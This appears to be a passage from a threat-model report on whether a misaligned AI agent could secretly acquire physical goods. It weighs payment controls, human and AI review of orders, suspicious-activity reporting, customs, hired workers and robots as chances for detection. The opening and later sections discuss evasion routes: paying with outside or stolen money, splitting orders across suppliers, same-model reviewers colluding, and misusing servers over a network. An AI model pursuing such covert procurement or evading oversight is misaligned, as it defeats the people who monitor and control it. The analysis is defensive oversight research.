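| Cost-centre owner | May see the charge | Sees no charge |
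| Auditors | May include the order in a sample | Have no reason to look, unless the front company is audited |
| Supplier | Knows the customer and expects payment | May ask a new customer for references or payment in advance |
| Bank | Sees an ordinary payment by an old customer | Compares the payment with what a new customer said it would do |

An order paid for with the employer's money attracts fewer questions when it is placed but leaves much more evidence. Investigators who became suspicious of one order could search the ledger for every other order the agent had placed. If the agent used outside money, they would first have to find the front company, and there would be no missing company funds to prompt a search.

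The AI also has to obtain the outside money. If it earns the money honestly, there is no theft to discover, though customers, banks and tax authorities will have records of the income. If it steals the money, it faces payment controls again, this time at the victim's company. About 20 in 100 attempted payment frauds succeed, according to AFP's survey, and treasury staff, who watch the bank accounts, are the most likely to discover them. Among organisations that experienced payment fraud, 20% recovered none of the money they lost, but 30% recovered more than three-quarters of it. If the AI spends stolen money on a machine with a three-month lead time, the victim and the banks have three months to trace the payment before the machine ships.

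Paying with outside money but having the goods sent to the employer would combine some disadvantages of both. The warehouse would receive a crate with no matching purchase order, and a clerk would have to ask around to find out whose it was.

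## Human review of unusual orders

A clerk who asks around about an unexpected crate is reviewing an order, even if that isn't officially part of the job. People in similar positions have exposed a planned bombing and a nine-year fraud because they knew things the purchasing records didn't show. But review has also failed badly. American drug distributors had a legal duty to look for suspicious orders, yet they sent almost nine million opioid pills in two years to one pharmacy in a town of 406 people.

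### A package to be collected

In January 2011 Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old student in Lubbock, Texas, ordered concentrated phenol from the website of Carolina Biological Supply. Phenol is a toxic chemical with ordinary uses, but it can also be used to make an explosive. The package went to a local terminal of the trucking company Con-way Freight. According to FreightWaves' *Con-way Freight helps FBI arrest terror suspect*, staff there became suspicious when Aldawsari called and asked them to hold a package that was coming for him.

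The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Resident Arrested on Charge of Attempted Use of Weapon* reports that Con-way returned the package and called the police, and that the supplier reported the order to the FBI on 1 February. Aldawsari falsely claimed a university connection and said the chemical was for his own off-campus research. The supplier kept asking questions, and he eventually cancelled the order. He had given his real name and phone numbers, as CBS News' *Texas bomb plot* points out, so the FBI had little trouble finding him. Agents searched his flat twice and arrested him on 23 February, and a jury later convicted him.

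A database would have held a name, a product, a quantity and a delivery address, none of them obviously false. Con-way's staff knew how customers of a freight terminal normally behave. The supplier's staff knew who usually buys concentrated phenol, and presumably knew that university researchers have their chemicals delivered to the university. They could also ask a follow-up question when an answer sounded odd.

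However, Aldawsari had already bought two other ingredients in December, apparently without anyone reporting the purchases. His explanation was also poor, and an AI agent could write a better one. An agent working for a university laboratory would also have a genuine affiliation and a sensible delivery address.

### Fajitas that nobody ate

Gilberto Escamilla worked at a juvenile detention centre in Cameron County, Texas. For nine years he ordered fajitas with the county's money, intercepted the deliveries and sold the food to his own customers. The total came to $1.2 million, or about $2,600 a week.

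In August 2017 Escamilla missed a day's work for a medical appointment. A driver from the supplier, Labatt Food Service, phoned the centre's kitchen to say that its 800 pounds of fajitas had arrived, according to MyRGV's *50 years prison sentence given in fajita theft case* (2018). The kitchen did not serve fajitas. The driver told staff that he had been delivering them since 2008, according to WPXI. CBS News' *Texas Man Arrested After Stealing $1.2M Worth Of Fajitas* reports that investigators found packages of fajitas in Escamilla's refrigerator and only then checked the supplier's invoices. He pleaded guilty and received a 50-year sentence.

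For nine years, no one compared what the kitchen staff knew about the menu with what the driver knew about past deliveries. The payments alone would have looked normal, because they went to a food company that supplied a building where people had to be fed.

Escamilla's absence mattered as much as the driver's call. Many banks make employees in sensitive jobs take two weeks off in a row, partly so that somebody else will see their work. An AI agent doesn't take time off, but its employer could get a similar effect by occasionally sending the agent's order confirmations to someone else, or by having a person receive its deliveries for a week.

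### Opioids in West Virginia

Opioids are addictive painkillers such as hydrocodone and oxycodone. In the US, distributors buy them from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. A distributor must have a system for detecting suspicious orders, which include orders of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from the normal pattern. It must report these orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which has made clear since at least 2007 that a distributor shouldn't ship them.

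The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) describes distributors' opioid shipments to West Virginia. Over ten years, pharmacies in Williamson, a town of about 3,000 people, received 20.8 million opioid pills, almost two a day for every resident. The pharmacy in Kermit, a town of 406, received enough in two years to give every resident about 30 a day. It also had customers from elsewhere, but it received over 13 million doses between 2006 and 2012, while four chain pharmacies in the area each received between 1.5 and 2.7 million over a longer period.

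The three largest distributors set monthly limits, or thresholds, for each pharmacy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit described their formulas in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025), a lawsuit by two local governments. AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) tripled the pharmacy's average monthly order over the previous four months. Cardinal Health quadrupled the average for pharmacies of a similar size. McKesson applied its own multiplier to the pharmacy's past purchases.

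A pharmacy that normally ordered 10,000 pills a month would have had a limit of 30,000 under AmerisourceBergen's formula. If it then ordered 25,000 a month for four months, its recalculated limit would be 75,000. This kind of limit detects sudden jumps, but it rises along with orders that grow steadily.

An order over the limit went to an employee for review. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 over-limit orders from one pharmacy and reported 16 of them, about 2%, to the DEA as suspicious. McKesson reported no suspicious orders from West Virginia pharmacies until August 2013, then reported more than 10,000 in under four and a half years.

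### Why the reviewers let the orders through

Distributors earned money from the orders they were reviewing, and a refusal could send the customer to a competitor. The appeals court describes an email in which an AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were near their limits, so that they could ask for an increase and avoid having "a bunch of orders" reported. McKesson employees said that the company's limit increases were "almost automatic".

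In June 2008, Cardinal raised one Williamson pharmacy's hydrocodone limit five times in two weeks, to 155,000 doses a month, fifteen times the original figure. Cardinal's files contained no reason for any of the increases. The pharmacy didn't reach the new limit in almost three years, so the limit triggered no reviews of its hydrocodone orders.

Limits could work when a distributor enforced them. H.D. Smith, a smaller company, let one pharmacy's monthly hydrocodone supply rise from 19,100 to 224,400 doses within five months in 2007. After the company introduced thresholds in 2008, the pharmacy could buy fewer than 50,000 doses a month.

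The DEA struggled to handle the reports it did receive. McKesson told the committee that local DEA offices had asked it to stop sending reports of excessive orders because the reports were swamping the fax machines and were not useful. In 2006 the DEA had two investigators for such cases in all of West Virginia. Cencora still cites the DEA's inaction in its defence. It says that it reported more than 50 suspicious orders from one pharmacy before ending sales to it in 2016, and that the DEA left another pharmacy registered despite several reports (Cencora).

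McKesson settled with the federal government for $13 million in 2008 and $150 million in 2017, and Cardinal for $34 million in 2008 and $44 million in 2016 (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2018). The later settlements suggest the earlier penalties had not changed the companies' conduct enough. State and local governments eventually obtained $21 billion from the three distributors, according to Healthcare Dive.

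How much blame the distributors deserve is still in dispute. Doctors wrote the prescriptions, many of them in good faith, and the trial judge in the West Virginia lawsuit found in 2022 that the distributors had substantially complied with their duties. The appeals court threw out that judgment in October 2025, holding that he had misunderstood those duties. Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025) reports that the local governments want $2.5 billion. In January 2026 the distributors were arguing that the judge's findings of fact still stood.

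The opioid case is more worrying for the ordering claim than the frauds by impostors are. The pharmacies were licensed businesses that used their own names, paid their bills and had been customers for years. An employer's AI agent would look much the same to a supplier. Aldawsari was easier to refuse because he was a stranger whose first order for phenol looked odd.

### Nine real alarms among ten thousand

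Stricter checks also harm honest customers. As part of the $21 billion settlement, distributors agreed to use data-based limits for ten years. NCJA describes pharmacies losing supplies without notice because of limits that distributors weren't allowed to disclose to them. A pharmacist in New York told Fortune (2023) that there was no reason to cut off drugs for legitimate patients. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes reports that the limits discourage pharmacies from ordering buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction.

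The problem is much worse when harmful orders are rare. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders, of which 10 are harmful, and software catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Reviewing all the flags at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, and a reviewer might work for weeks without seeing a harmful order. The filter for printed gun parts had the same problem, although harmful files were ten times as common there.

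More information can improve the ratio. Suppose a reviewer next checks whether the delivery address fits the customer's business. It doesn't for 80% of the harmful orders and 2% of the honest ones. For the orders that remain, the reviewer rings the customer's head office on a number from public records and asks about the purchase. This turns up a problem for 75% of the harmful orders and 1% of the honest ones:

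| After this step | Harmful orders still flagged | Honest orders still flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software check | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Address check | 7.2 | 200 | 3.5% |
| Phone call | 5.4 | 2 | 73% |

The reviewer now makes about 207 calls instead of investigating 10,000 orders in full. But each step also clears some harmful orders, so the process catches 5.4 of the original 10. The percentages are invented. The calculation also assumes that the steps fail independently, but an order with a good cover story might well pass all of them.

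Checking fewer kinds of goods also raises the share of flags that are correct. If all 10 harmful orders are among 10,000 orders for a few dangerous chemicals, the same software gives 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about one flag in 12 is correct. A seller of phenol therefore has a better chance of spotting a real threat than a machine shop that makes brackets.

The DEA suggested several useful comparisons to distributors in 2006 and 2007. One was to compare a pharmacy's orders for controlled drugs with its other purchases, since an ordinary pharmacy also buys antibiotics and blood pressure tablets. H.D. Smith stopped one pharmacy's hydrocodone orders in 2011 after controlled drugs made up nearly 80% of its purchases in a month. Another pharmacy told AmerisourceBergen which doctors wrote many of its painkiller prescriptions. One of them practised more than five hours' drive away,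 which would have been more informative than the size of the orders.

Rarity doesn't explain most of the opioid reviewers' failures, because the worst pharmacies placed many suspicious orders. An AI's orders, though, might be as rare as the 10 in the example. If the AI's employer really is the customer, the address will be right and head office may well confirm the purchase. The reviewer would then need information from inside the company, such as whether any planned job needs the goods.

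### How often people click "approve"

Inside the company, a manager may have to approve dozens of an AI agent's requests in a day. Good figures on such approvals come from programming, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

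Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing what the study was measuring. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

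Anthropic was making auto mode its default when it published these results, so it had an interest in them. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But boredom probably affects purchasing managers too, and few of them will face a request as obviously bad as the one in the test. They would be much more likely to miss an order for 15 extra pump housings.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, compared with 3% of requests to run individual commands. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but people seem to think harder about a plan. A purchasing manager might therefore do better to spend half an hour reviewing the agent's monthly buying plan than to approve 200 orders one by one. Software could then hold any order that departed from the plan.

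The manager could also make it harder to approve orders by reflex. For example, the screen could show the production job behind an order and the stock in the warehouse, and ask the manager to enter the quantity needed. This would take too long for routine orders such as boxes of gloves, so it would suit a small number of large or unfamiliar orders.

People who get tired of approving requests tend to turn the requests off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Managers who must approve every purchase may do something similar, such as signing broad mandates or raising the agent's limit.

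### AI reviewers and their blind spots

An AI reviewer could read all million orders in the example without getting bored. It could also do much of the follow-up by looking up addresses and comparing each order with past ones. If the Texas county had given such a reviewer the detention centre's menus along with its food orders, it could have flagged the fajita orders in the first week.

Auto mode is a working example of one AI system checking another's actions. Anthropic analyzed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 2.4% of those under auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because a model did the grading and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

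Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. The automated check missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Publishing code can be routine or a leak, depending on who can see the destination. Similarly, a reviewer of purchases would need to know who has access to a delivery address.

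The experiment also shows that a second reviewer may add little. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A second AI reviewer might also add little because it could miss the same bad orders as the first. If each reviewer independently misses 10% of bad orders, both miss only 1%. But if a shared blind spot accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, both miss just over 8%, so the second reviewer hardly helps. Copies of one model could easily share blind spots, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did over the onion contract.

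Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap, though they may have learned from much of the same text. Giving the reviewer different evidence also helps. If the reviewer reads only the buying agent's explanation, a persuasive explanation can mislead both of them, as one did in the Mythos 5 incident. If the reviewer reads stock counts and customers' orders directly from the ERP system, the buying agent would also have to alter those records to mislead it.

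If the buyer is misaligned, a reviewer built on the same model might share its unwanted goal and knowingly approve a bad order. A human reviewer, even a tired one, is less likely to share that goal, which is a reason to have people review the orders with the largest possible consequences. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to important systems.

### Joining up the reports

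Even an alert reviewer at one of 50 suppliers normally sees only that supplier's part of a project. In December 2010 and January 2011, Aldawsari bought the two acids, a gas mask, a hazmat suit and laboratory glassware. The phenol order would have seemed much more suspicious to a reviewer who knew about those purchases.

Suppose one customer in 1,000 buys chemical A and one in 1,000 buys chemical B, for unrelated reasons. Only one in a million would buy both, so the combination is a much stronger signal than either purchase alone. But legitimate purchases are often related. A university laboratory may buy both chemicals every month, so an investigator still has to know who the customer is.

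The FBI collects such reports about explosive precursors, the chemicals from which people can make explosives. Its Operation Flashpoint began in four American cities in July 2021 and asks businesses to report suspicious purchases. About 250,000 US businesses sell chemicals that could be dangerous in the right quantity, according to FOX 13 News' *Bay Area businesses warned by FBI to watch for suspicious chemical purchases*. The FBI advises sellers to learn what quantities are usual, ask for identification and keep a log of large purchases. It also warns that police should not act on one indicator alone.

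EU law goes further and makes reporting compulsory. A business or online marketplace that considers a transaction in listed chemicals suspicious must report it to a national contact point within 24 hours, whether or not the sale went ahead. Sellers must also report significant thefts and disappearances. The contact point can then compare reports from sellers that normally have no contact with each other, such as a pharmacy, a garden centre and a website. The UK has a similar duty.

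Banks have the largest system of this kind. A US bank that suspects a crime sends a suspicious activity report to the Treasury's FinCEN, usually within 30 days. Investigators can search the reports by name, address or account number, so a report about a strange payment may become useful years later when another bank reports the same person. US law also protects banks from lawsuits when they share certain suspicions with one another.

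The weakness is volume, since FinCEN receives more than four million of these reports a year. A bank can be fined for failing to report but seldom suffers for reporting too much, so it has a strong incentive to report doubtful cases. Investigators then have to deal with the false alarms, much as the DEA did with McKesson's faxes.

Opioid distributors could see their own sales to a pharmacy but not each other's, so a pharmacy that lost one supplier could look for another. In 2015, H.D. Smith resumed sales to a pharmacy that two other distributors had recently dropped, even though the pharmacy had told H.D. Smith that one of them dropped it because of its hydrocodone orders.

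The national settlement requires the three largest distributors to pool their data in a clearinghouse, so that each has to consider the others' shipments (National Opioid Settlement). The plan covers controlled and other prescription drugs and, where possible, what pharmacies dispense to patients (National Opioid Settlement, 2022). Four years later, McKesson still described on its website how the clearinghouse "will be used".

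The DEA already had a shared record, because manufacturers and distributors were reporting about 90 million transactions a year to it, enough to show every distributor's sales to the pharmacy in Kermit. But before 2010 the agency mainly used the data to strengthen cases it had already opened, partly because errors and technical limits made the records hard to search. It also had a policy of not telling distributors which customers it suspected, out of fairness to those customers.

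AI could make such a database much easier to search, but no database exists for most of the goods an AI might want. A machine shop with doubts about a bracket can call the FBI, but it has no official list of suspicious brackets to check, and no office routinely collects other shops' doubts. Server dealers know only their own customers' orders, so a buyer who splits a large purchase among five dealers may look to each like a company of ordinary size.

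## Shipping, receipt and final use

Once a dealer or factory accepts an order, it hands the goods to freight companies and customs officers, who usually know less about the buyer than the seller does. But someone at the other end must unpack the goods and get them working, and that person may learn more than anyone else in the chain.

### A milling machine from Taiwan

Suppose the pump company buys a two-tonne computer-controlled milling machine from a manufacturer in Taiwan for $60,000. The manufacturer hires a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, to book space on a ship. The shipping line issues a bill of lading, a receipt for the crate that also states who may collect it. In the US, a customs broker declares the machine on the pump company's behalf, and a truck takes it from the port to the factory.

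| Who handles it | What they mainly check | What they usually can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Freight forwarder | Addresses, size, weight, sanctions lists, who is paying | What the machine will make |
| Customs officers | Description, tariff code, value, country of origin, importer | Whether the crate matches its description, unless they open it |
| Truck driver | Pickup number and delivery address | What is in the crate |
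| Warehouse clerk | Number of crates, visible damage | Why the company bought the machine |

The clerk's signature on the delivery note shows only that somebody accepted the crate. If the buyer has no room for it, a commercial warehouse will store it for a fee. The warehouse staff will mostly want to know who is paying, how heavy the crate is and whether the contents are dangerous.

Customs officers can open the crate but seldom do. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2016 that officers X-rayed or searched roughly 5% of sea containers entering the US. The estimate is old, and the share opened by hand was smaller. Officers focus on containers that look risky, so a machine tool addressed to an established manufacturer would probably pass unopened.

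### The end of duty-free parcels

The share of small parcels that officers open must be much lower, if only because there are so many. Until 2025, the de minimis exemption let a person in the US import up to $800 worth of goods a day without paying duty. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026) counts 1.36 billion such shipments in the 2024 fiscal year, almost ten times as many as in 2015. That is about 3.7 million a day. Inspecting 1% of them for five minutes each would take about 390 officers working full time.

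The agency thinks criminals chose small parcels partly because they expected this volume to hide them. President Trump suspended the exemption for most imports in July 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used for his tariffs did not authorise them. It did not rule on the exemption, and Trump renewed the suspension the same day. In June the agency wrote the suspension into its regulations. Congress has passed a law that ends the exemption in July 2027, so duty-free parcels are unlikely to return soon.

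The owner, the purchaser or a licensed customs broker now has to file a customs entry for most postal goods worth up to $2,500, with a bond that guarantees payment of the duty. The entry gives the goods' description, origin, tariff code and value. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026) also requires an entry for parcels that arrive by other means. The trial circuit boards for the school's air-quality sensors could once have entered with little paperwork, but someone now has to declare them.

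This leaves a record that connects each parcel to a named person or company, which could help an investigator who already suspects the buyer. It does less to stop a parcel from entering the country. The postal entry is due by the 7th of the month after arrival, so a parcel that arrives on 15 April could be with the buyer for three weeks before the deadline. Separate international postal rules also apply. The listed details don't include what the goods are for, and an AI that orders from a domestic supplier doesn't have to deal with customs.

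### Cargo on the wrong truck

Freight thieves have used false documents and messages to redirect goods that genuine customers ordered. In a fictitious pickup, thieves pose as the trucking company assigned to collect a load, and warehouse staff hand it over to them. According to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026), fictitious pickups made up 25% of the 547 incidents that the theft-tracking service CargoNet recorded in the US and Canada in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. That is about 137 fictitious pickups, or ten a week.

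Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* reports that losses rose 60% that year. Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) puts losses at $718.9 million for the first nine months of 2026, 39% more than in the same period of 2025, though the number of incidents fell by a quarter. The average documented theft was worth $448,456. Nineteen thefts in the third quarter were worth at least $1 million each, and many involved expensive electronics or materials for data centres, which an AI might also want.

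These totals include thefts without deception, such as driving off with a trailer. Such thefts still caused most of the losses, according to FleetOwner's *Holiday-season cargo theft surges as thieves expand tactics and target high-demand freight* (2025). But individual frauds can be large. In June 2026, Manhattan prosecutors charged a ring with taking nearly $5 million in goods through impersonation, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet supports Manhattan district attorney indictment targeting multistate cargo theft ring* (2026).

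Food Logistics reports that some thieves have bought established trucking companies and used their good names to book loads they never intended to deliver. Others take over a real carrier's email or phone account. Verisk warns that a criminal who changes the delivery address after pickup can avoid controls that apply only to the choice of carrier. An AI with stolen access might do something similar, even if the driver is honest.

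However, the intended customer is still waiting for the goods and will probably ask within days where they are. The thieves also have people to unload the truck and sell the contents. Documents alone could only get the cargo to the wrong building. FleetOwner's 2025 article says the most effective defences are to slow down at pickup and check more carefully who is collecting, which takes the warehouse some extra time on every load.

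### Someone to open the crate

When the pump company's milling machine arrives, someone has to lift it off the truck with a forklift, bolt it down and level it. An electrician connects it to an industrial power supply, and a technician makes test cuts and measures them. After that, somebody has to load metal, replace worn cutters and clear away the shavings. An AI agent could write the cutting programs and perhaps run the controls over the network, but it can't do the rest without people or robots.

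The company's own staff would do all this as part of their jobs. They already have the tools and the building. A machine unrelated to pumps would surprise them more than another milling machine, which they would hardly find unusual.

A buyer with no staff could send its parts to a contract assembler, which has its own premises, power and test equipment. But the assembler would need to know what the product should do. If a unit failed testing, the assembler's engineers would want to discuss the problem with somebody who understood the design. An AI could do this by email or phone, though each answer would tell the engineers more about the product.

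### Hiring people by the task

An AI with a building but no staff could try to hire people for individual jobs. RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people, advertises more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, and suggests collecting a package as a possible task. Far fewer tasks seem to be on offer. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 task listings on 31 May 2026, all but one of them on RentAHuman. About half required physical action. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the listings, and only 72, posted under 20 displayed names, were labelled as coming from an agent or bot.

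Those labels may be wrong. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks and found that about a third came through software connections instead of the web page. People could have posted some of these, but the site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, so workers could not reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them.

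The median pay was $25, and the median listing attracted 29 applications. One account that posted through a software connection offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell, explaining, "I need a body," and received 31 applications. However, requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places across all the listings. Gadget Review reports that a $40 job to collect a parcel from a post office drew 30 applicants but remained undone. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who spent two days on the site and earned nothing, although one agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours about delivering flowers.

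Plenty of people are willing to do jobs for AI agents, but the agents, or the people behind them, have been poor at getting jobs finished. That could change quickly as agents improve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to repeat these measurements on other sites and over longer periods. It also says that filters for harmful tasks would have to consider combinations of harmless-looking steps, which is difficult if an agent spreads the steps over several sites.

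Andon Labs gives a better example of assembly in *Towards a happy future with AI employers*. Its office agent, Bengt, hired a man called Vadim to put together a gym. Bengt phoned him with instructions, watched through a camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. Bengt did not tell Vadim that it was an AI or that it was watching, which Andon Labs considers a mistake. Vadim had guessed that it was an AI because it sounded like a bot on the phone, and he had no complaints.

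According to ProgKids, a blog, Bengt had been refused eight times on the odd-job site Taskrabbit before this, and Andon Labs had already bought the equipment. The project therefore tested whether an agent could find and direct a worker, which it did successfully. But gym equipment is an ordinary product that people know how to assemble. If the AI had designed the machine itself, it would have to write the instructions and work out from a camera picture what had gone wrong. YeckehZaare found that 37% of listings asked for photos as proof of the work, but a photo that shows a bolt in place usually can't show whether it is tight enough.

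### Robots

An AI with capable robots could do some of this work without hiring people. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) described Neo, a $20,000 home robot from the company 1X that can carry about 55 pounds and runs for four hours on a charge. It sometimes fell over, and it did no tasks autonomously in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test.

Progress has been fast, though. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a round knob and hanging up a shirt. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. None of the challenges involved assembling and testing an unfamiliar machine.

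Industrial robots have welded and painted cars for decades, but engineers first have to set up the production line and teach the robots each movement. AI could take over more of that engineering. In an experiment by Anthropic, two teams of volunteers tried to program an unfamiliar four-legged robot to fetch a ball. Only the team that could use Claude made substantial progress towards having the robot fetch the ball autonomously. Because the volunteers were in the room with the robot, the experiment is stronger evidence that AI can help people work with new hardware than that it could do the work without them.

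Repair may be even harder to automate, because each fault is different. In October 2026 the data company HUMXN (2026) began offering free plumbing, electrical and other home services in three US cities to record skilled tradespeople at work and use the recordings to train robots. Companies pay for such recordings because they don't yet have all the training data they need.

Somebody also has to unpack the first robot, charge it and repair it if it is damaged in a fall. A company that already has working robots could use them to unpack others, so this mainly holds back an AI that starts without any.

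### From one delivery to a working factory

If the AI needs only one device that works when somebody plugs it in, hiring someone for an afternoon might be enough. Ongoing production requires premises, electricity, repairs and a steady supply of materials.

Suppose a workshop has 20 machines, and each breaks down once in every 100 working days on average. In a year of 250 working days, it will have:

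20 × 250 ÷ 100 = 50 breakdowns

That is about one a week. Many will require a technician, a spare part or both, and every spare part is another order.

Large projects also need a lot of power. A thousand AI servers that draw 10 kilowatts each use 10 megawatts, about as much as 8,000 American homes, not counting cooling. The local electricity company would have to plan the connection and would want to know who would pay for it.

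All this gives people more time to notice something. Suppose that anyone who spends a day around the goods has a 1 in 10,000 chance of realising their hidden purpose. If a single delivery occupies five people for a day, the chance that one of them realises is about 0.05%. If a workshop employs ten people for 250 days, the chance is:

1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

After three years it is 53%. The daily figure is invented, and the real one probably wouldn't stay constant. Workers who have believed a false story for a month may stop thinking about it, as the staff at Oak Ridge perhaps did. But new employees ask questions, finished products have to go somewhere, and one person's day off can expose an arrangement that has lasted for years, as happened with the fajitas.

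AI agents have kept small businesses running for months, but openly and with human staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's two full-time shop workers in San Francisco are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Willison recounts that the baristas at the Stockholm café noticed the agent's strange orders almost at once. RentAHuman says on its Y Combinator page that it is also trying out an AI-managed laundromat, partly to learn how agents recover when something goes wrong. Because none of these businesses was hiding anything, they provide no evidence about how long a secret would last.

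A company that makes or uses ordinary goods may not need to hide its work. If a data centre's own AI agent orders extra servers, the staff will install them, and the building already has power, cooling and a repair contract. The agent could then misuse the servers over the network without another delivery. It would still depend on the staff to replace failed parts and keep the cooling running, and they could disconnect the servers if they discovered the misuse.
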